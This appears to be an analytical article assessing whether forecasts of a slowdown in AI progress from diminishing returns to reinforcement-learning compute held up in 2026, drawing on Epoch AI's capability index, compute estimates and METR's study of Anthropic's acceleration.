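Many people took Ord's estimate as a reason to expect slower progress overall. In early 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which has a podcast about AI, called his work the best public analysis of the question it knew of. It explained that analysts had come to expect slower improvement because more than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement had come from longer thinking, a gain that developers could not repeat until they had many more chips.

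By July the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, had changed his mind. He said the episode might be "the worst-timed thing" he had ever published, because coding agents had improved sharply just as he was finishing it. The best explanation he knew of was that scaling and RL had worked again. He also listed seven pieces of evidence from 2026, including that inference scaling had mattered less than people had believed.

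Ord himself argued more narrowly that adding compute would contribute less to progress than before, and he left open how far improved algorithms or AI-assisted research might make up for it. He told readers that he expected progress to slow, but said this was not his main point. His October essay had encouraged the broader reading by concluding that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence." When a reader questioned that line, he agreed that it sounded stronger than he had intended, and in the November version he wrote "may be losing."

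In February he estimated that the boost AI had received from compute since 2020 would become about half as important. He did not expect developers to stop scaling RL, and suggested they might split their effort among pretraining, RL and inference in a ratio of about 3:1:2. He expected only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He also thought METR's time horizons might keep rising, partly because developers would spend more on inference.

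The fast progress of 2026 is weak evidence for or against Ord's estimate, because developers may have added a great deal of RL compute or improved something else, and the leading developers have not disclosed which.

Ord's *Broad Timelines* makes a separate forecast, with a median of 2038, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He sets so wide a range mainly because experts disagree so much, so someone could accept his estimate of RL's returns and still expect such a system much sooner.

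## Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown by 2026

Ord argued that each tenfold increase in RL compute yields little improvement. Five months earlier, in May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI had forecast that growth in RL compute would drop sharply within about a year, and that reasoning models might then improve more slowly. RL compute growth has very probably slowed as he expected, but benchmark scores have kept rising at least as fast as before.

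### When RL would reach the limit

OpenAI raised RL compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. In his essay for Epoch AI, Josh You wrote that if developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every three to five months, it would soon reach the limit set by total training compute, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.

The date depends on how far RL still had to go. As a guide to the RL compute of leading models he used DeepSeek-R1, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and he put the largest training runs above 10²⁶. With 10²⁶ as the limit, the gap is a factor of 167, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. The limit also rises, by about 0.05 orders of magnitude a month, so the time to close the gap is:

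months = 2.2 / (1/m − 0.05)

Here *m* is the number of months that each tenfold increase takes. RL reaches the limit in about 8 months (January 2026) if *m* is 3 and in about 15 months (August 2026) if *m* is 5. Josh You's date was slightly earlier, "by 2026," which fits if o3 had already used several times as much RL compute as R1. DeepSeek's later figures imply a later range, March to December 2026 if R1 used only a quarter of the compute he assumed.

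He did not say how much progress might slow, but the step from o1 to o3 allows a rough estimate. That step added at most 4.4 ECI points for a tenfold increase in RL compute. At that rate, RL compute would contribute up to 10.6 points a year if it grew tenfold every five months, and up to 2.6 if it grew fourfold a year. Slowing from the first growth rate to the second would reduce the frontier's rise from 14 points a year to about 6, or to about 10 if RL caused only half of the 4.4 points.

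Besides compute, he worried that developers might not find, write or generate enough suitable problems. He was also very unsure how well training on mathematics and code would carry over to less clearly defined tasks. Labs might also have to run many experiments to learn which problems and reward methods work, so the final training run could be a small part of the total cost. If that overhead persisted, RL might not scale as far as people expected.

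He also wrote that the slowdown might never come, because most of the progress so far could have come from better data and algorithms. In that case, models would keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed. He said that progress "may slow down," so fast progress does not strictly prove him wrong.

In early 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong used the same reasoning to make a firmer forecast. METR's time horizons were then doubling about every three and a half months. The writer's best guess was that growth would slow during 2026 and return to the old seven-month doubling in 2027, because RL would by then take up a sizable share of compute. Two years of fast growth would still have left time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. Growth in the measured horizons had not slowed by spring 2026, but the best models then became too capable for METR's older tasks to measure,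 so those tasks can't show whether the forecast was right.

### The trend since o1

The ECI allows a test over a longer period. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that did so, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The lines rise by 14 and 6 points a year respectively, as cited earlier. To estimate a range in which the next record should fall nine times out of ten, Epoch AI refitted the lines on 500 resampled versions of the scores and added the usual scatter of models around the line.

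A single trend line through the whole period could hide a late change in the rate of progress, so the data are split here at GPT-5. A line through the six records up to and including GPT-5 rises about 14 points a year, and a line through the eight records from GPT-5 to Fable 5 (August 2025 to June 2026) rises about 17. With so few models, the difference between 14 and 17 means little, but both rates are far above the 6 to 10 points a year that a slowdown would have produced.

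Epoch AI had tested the shape of the trend more formally in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from constant growth to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a particular date, to the earliest data. It then checked how well each predicted the following six months, added the next data point and repeated the process. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests.

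Several curves that keep accelerating fit the data almost as well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than that it has since followed a straight line. The study was also poorly suited to finding a slowdown, because only one of the eight curves, a line that can bend once at whatever date fits best, could have shown progress in reasoning models slowing.

On the fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark, a single straight line fitted best, with no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not aimed their RL at such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

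The exception matters because the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Josh You had doubted that RL would help as much in other areas, and the ECI does not disprove this. Its steady rise is evidence against a slowdown in the kinds of tasks that developers train for most.

For part of summer 2026, the slowdown seemed to have arrived as forecast. Fable 5 scored 162.48 on 9 June, and no model released by 13 August beat it. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.59, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06. By 13 August, the trend line stood at 164.5, two points above the record.

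However, nine weeks without a record is not unusual. o1 held the record for 104 days, and a new model in August that only matched Fable 5's score would still have been within Epoch AI's 90% range. GPT-6 Astra was back on the line in September, and Fable 5.2 was well above it in November, even allowing for the index's upward drift.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores can show whether progress slowed but not what drove it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study the causes more directly, using the company's internal data. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup was due to AI itself.

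Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team put in roughly the effort of two and a half full-time employees between 12 August and 29 October, and interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes data on pretraining and RL, the training compute used for each, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

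METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Calculation | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later gains look too large. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores could be the better guide to real ability. METR also noted that the models were close to the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

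The latest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The most important finding for the slowdown forecast is that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although it thought other factors had probably played a part when the speed-up began in late 2025. Anthropic's models were not yet contributing very significantly on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life." Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next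 year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This makes it especially hard to tell why progress sped up. METR had data on RL compute that could have tested Josh You's forecast at one company, but no figures from it are public. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and METR wrote that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

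Anthropic and METR both had interests in the outcome of the assessment. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and during the assessment Amodei called on the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A finding of rapid progress could help both the share sale and the call for a slowdown. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

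### AI assistance, late RL or more experiments

The strongest challenge to METR's 80% came from public data. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, that the industry's frontier had not sped up twice. OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic did the same in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI-assisted research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The simpler explanation for Anthropic's speedup would be that it began large-scale RL a year after OpenAI.

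The scores in Epoch AI's index broadly support this account. The table gives the average gain between the first and last model in each period:

| Developer | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 5.8 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.9 |
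| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22.4 |

Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.7, close to METR's estimate, while OpenAI's hardly changed after GPT-5. OpenAI also had good coding agents in 2026, so if agents were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, one would expect OpenAI to have sped up somewhat too. However, each figure is an average between only two models, so a single strong or weak release can change it substantially. Slower growth in RL compute may also have offset OpenAI's gains from its agents.

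METR's finding about compute does not rule out the late arrival of RL as an explanation. If Anthropic's RL stage was still small in 2025, the company could have increased it several-fold without adding much to its total training compute. METR's remark about other factors in late 2025 also leaves some room for this explanation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, made a different objection. He used an equation from Greenblatt in which progress depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on the compute available for research:

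progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 1.46, so labour explains less than half of the increase. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy more compute for their experiments, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to under 50%. He inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and did not measure it.

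This objection is compatible with METR's finding, which concerns training compute. Epoch AI has found that final training runs use only a minority of developers' research compute, so a lab can greatly expand its experiments without training larger models. This result also supports Josh You's caveat that the main training run is a small part of the cost.

There is separate evidence that AI was helping. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In the equation above, doubling labour would make progress about one and a half times as fast, which would account for a substantial part of METR's estimate, but not all of it.

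### RL's share of compute in 2026

There is only patchy evidence on whether RL reached the limit, which is a separate question from whether progress slowed. xAI seems to have reached it first. According to the company's own chart, Grok 4's RL stage was as large as its pretraining in July 2025, half a year before the earliest date in the calculation above.

The coding company Cursor went further with its model Composer 1.5. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor increased RL twentyfold on an unchanged base model and spent more compute on RL than on the base model's pretraining. This shows that RL compute can exceed pretraining compute, but Cursor is much smaller than the leading labs, and a modest base model would make that easier. By contrast, DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that its post-training budget was somewhat over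 10% of pretraining cost.

Evidence about the largest labs is mostly indirect. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, said in February 2026 that most of its work was now for RL (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). But a lab can spend heavily on data for RL tasks while most of its compute still goes to pretraining. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that post-training and additional RL compute alone drove 18 months of gains at OpenAI. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, so RL's share there could have fallen again.

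Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025. By spring he expected it to be faster, partly because he foresaw a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining. More pretraining raises total training compute, which gives RL more room to grow before it reaches the limit.

Anthropic's disclosure does not fit that expectation well. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the company's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and credited their improvement to algorithmic progress and RL. That is no more than Josh You's figure for the largest runs of early 2025. If the total includes RL, RL on those models also stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. A few models may still have used much more, such as Mythos Preview, which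 Greenblatt guessed had taken ten times as much.

RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in GPU time or FLOP, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15% to 35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a GPU-hour of RL performs half as many operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining, so a lab that divides its GPU time equally gets a third of its FLOP from RL. Budgets and chip supply limit GPU-hours, so RL can reach its practical limit while still using less FLOP than pretraining.

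The fourfold growth rate in Josh You's forecast has been accurate for OpenAI, the one company with a good estimate. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and thinks Anthropic's is probably growing faster. The limit may rise faster if revenue keeps accelerating. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

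### A limit without a slowdown

No leading lab has published the RL compute of a 2026 model, but the rapid growth that Josh You described is very unlikely to have lasted. If RL compute had grown tenfold every three months from R1's level in May 2025, it would have reached 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP by November 2026, more than a thousand times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for all of Grok 4's training. If it had grown tenfold every five months, it would have reached 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times Grok 4's total. The slower pace is barely conceivable for one very large run, but it does not fit Anthropic's statement about most of its models. Josh You's forecast about compute was therefore very probably right.

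The predicted slowdown in capability did not happen. OpenAI's models provide the clearest test, because the forecast extrapolated from them and the company began scaling RL before anyone else. Its standard models gained 12 points a year after GPT-5, the same rate as before. Unless OpenAI found an unusual amount of extra compute for RL, something else made up for the slower growth in RL compute.

Better algorithms and training data are the most likely explanations for the progress. They would explain how Anthropic improved its models so much without much larger training runs, and Josh You had allowed for them as an exception to the forecast. AI-assisted research probably also sped up Anthropic's progress during 2026, but it is a weaker explanation for the industry as a whole because the frontier was already rising 14 points a year before agents were much use to researchers.

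The slowdown could still come, particularly at Anthropic. If Anthropic began large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI, it would also reach the limit later, perhaps in 2027. A slowdown might not show in the ECI immediately. Epoch AI's trend line will not reach Fable 5.2's score of 174 until about mid-April 2027, so the record would stay above the trend for four months even if no better model came out.
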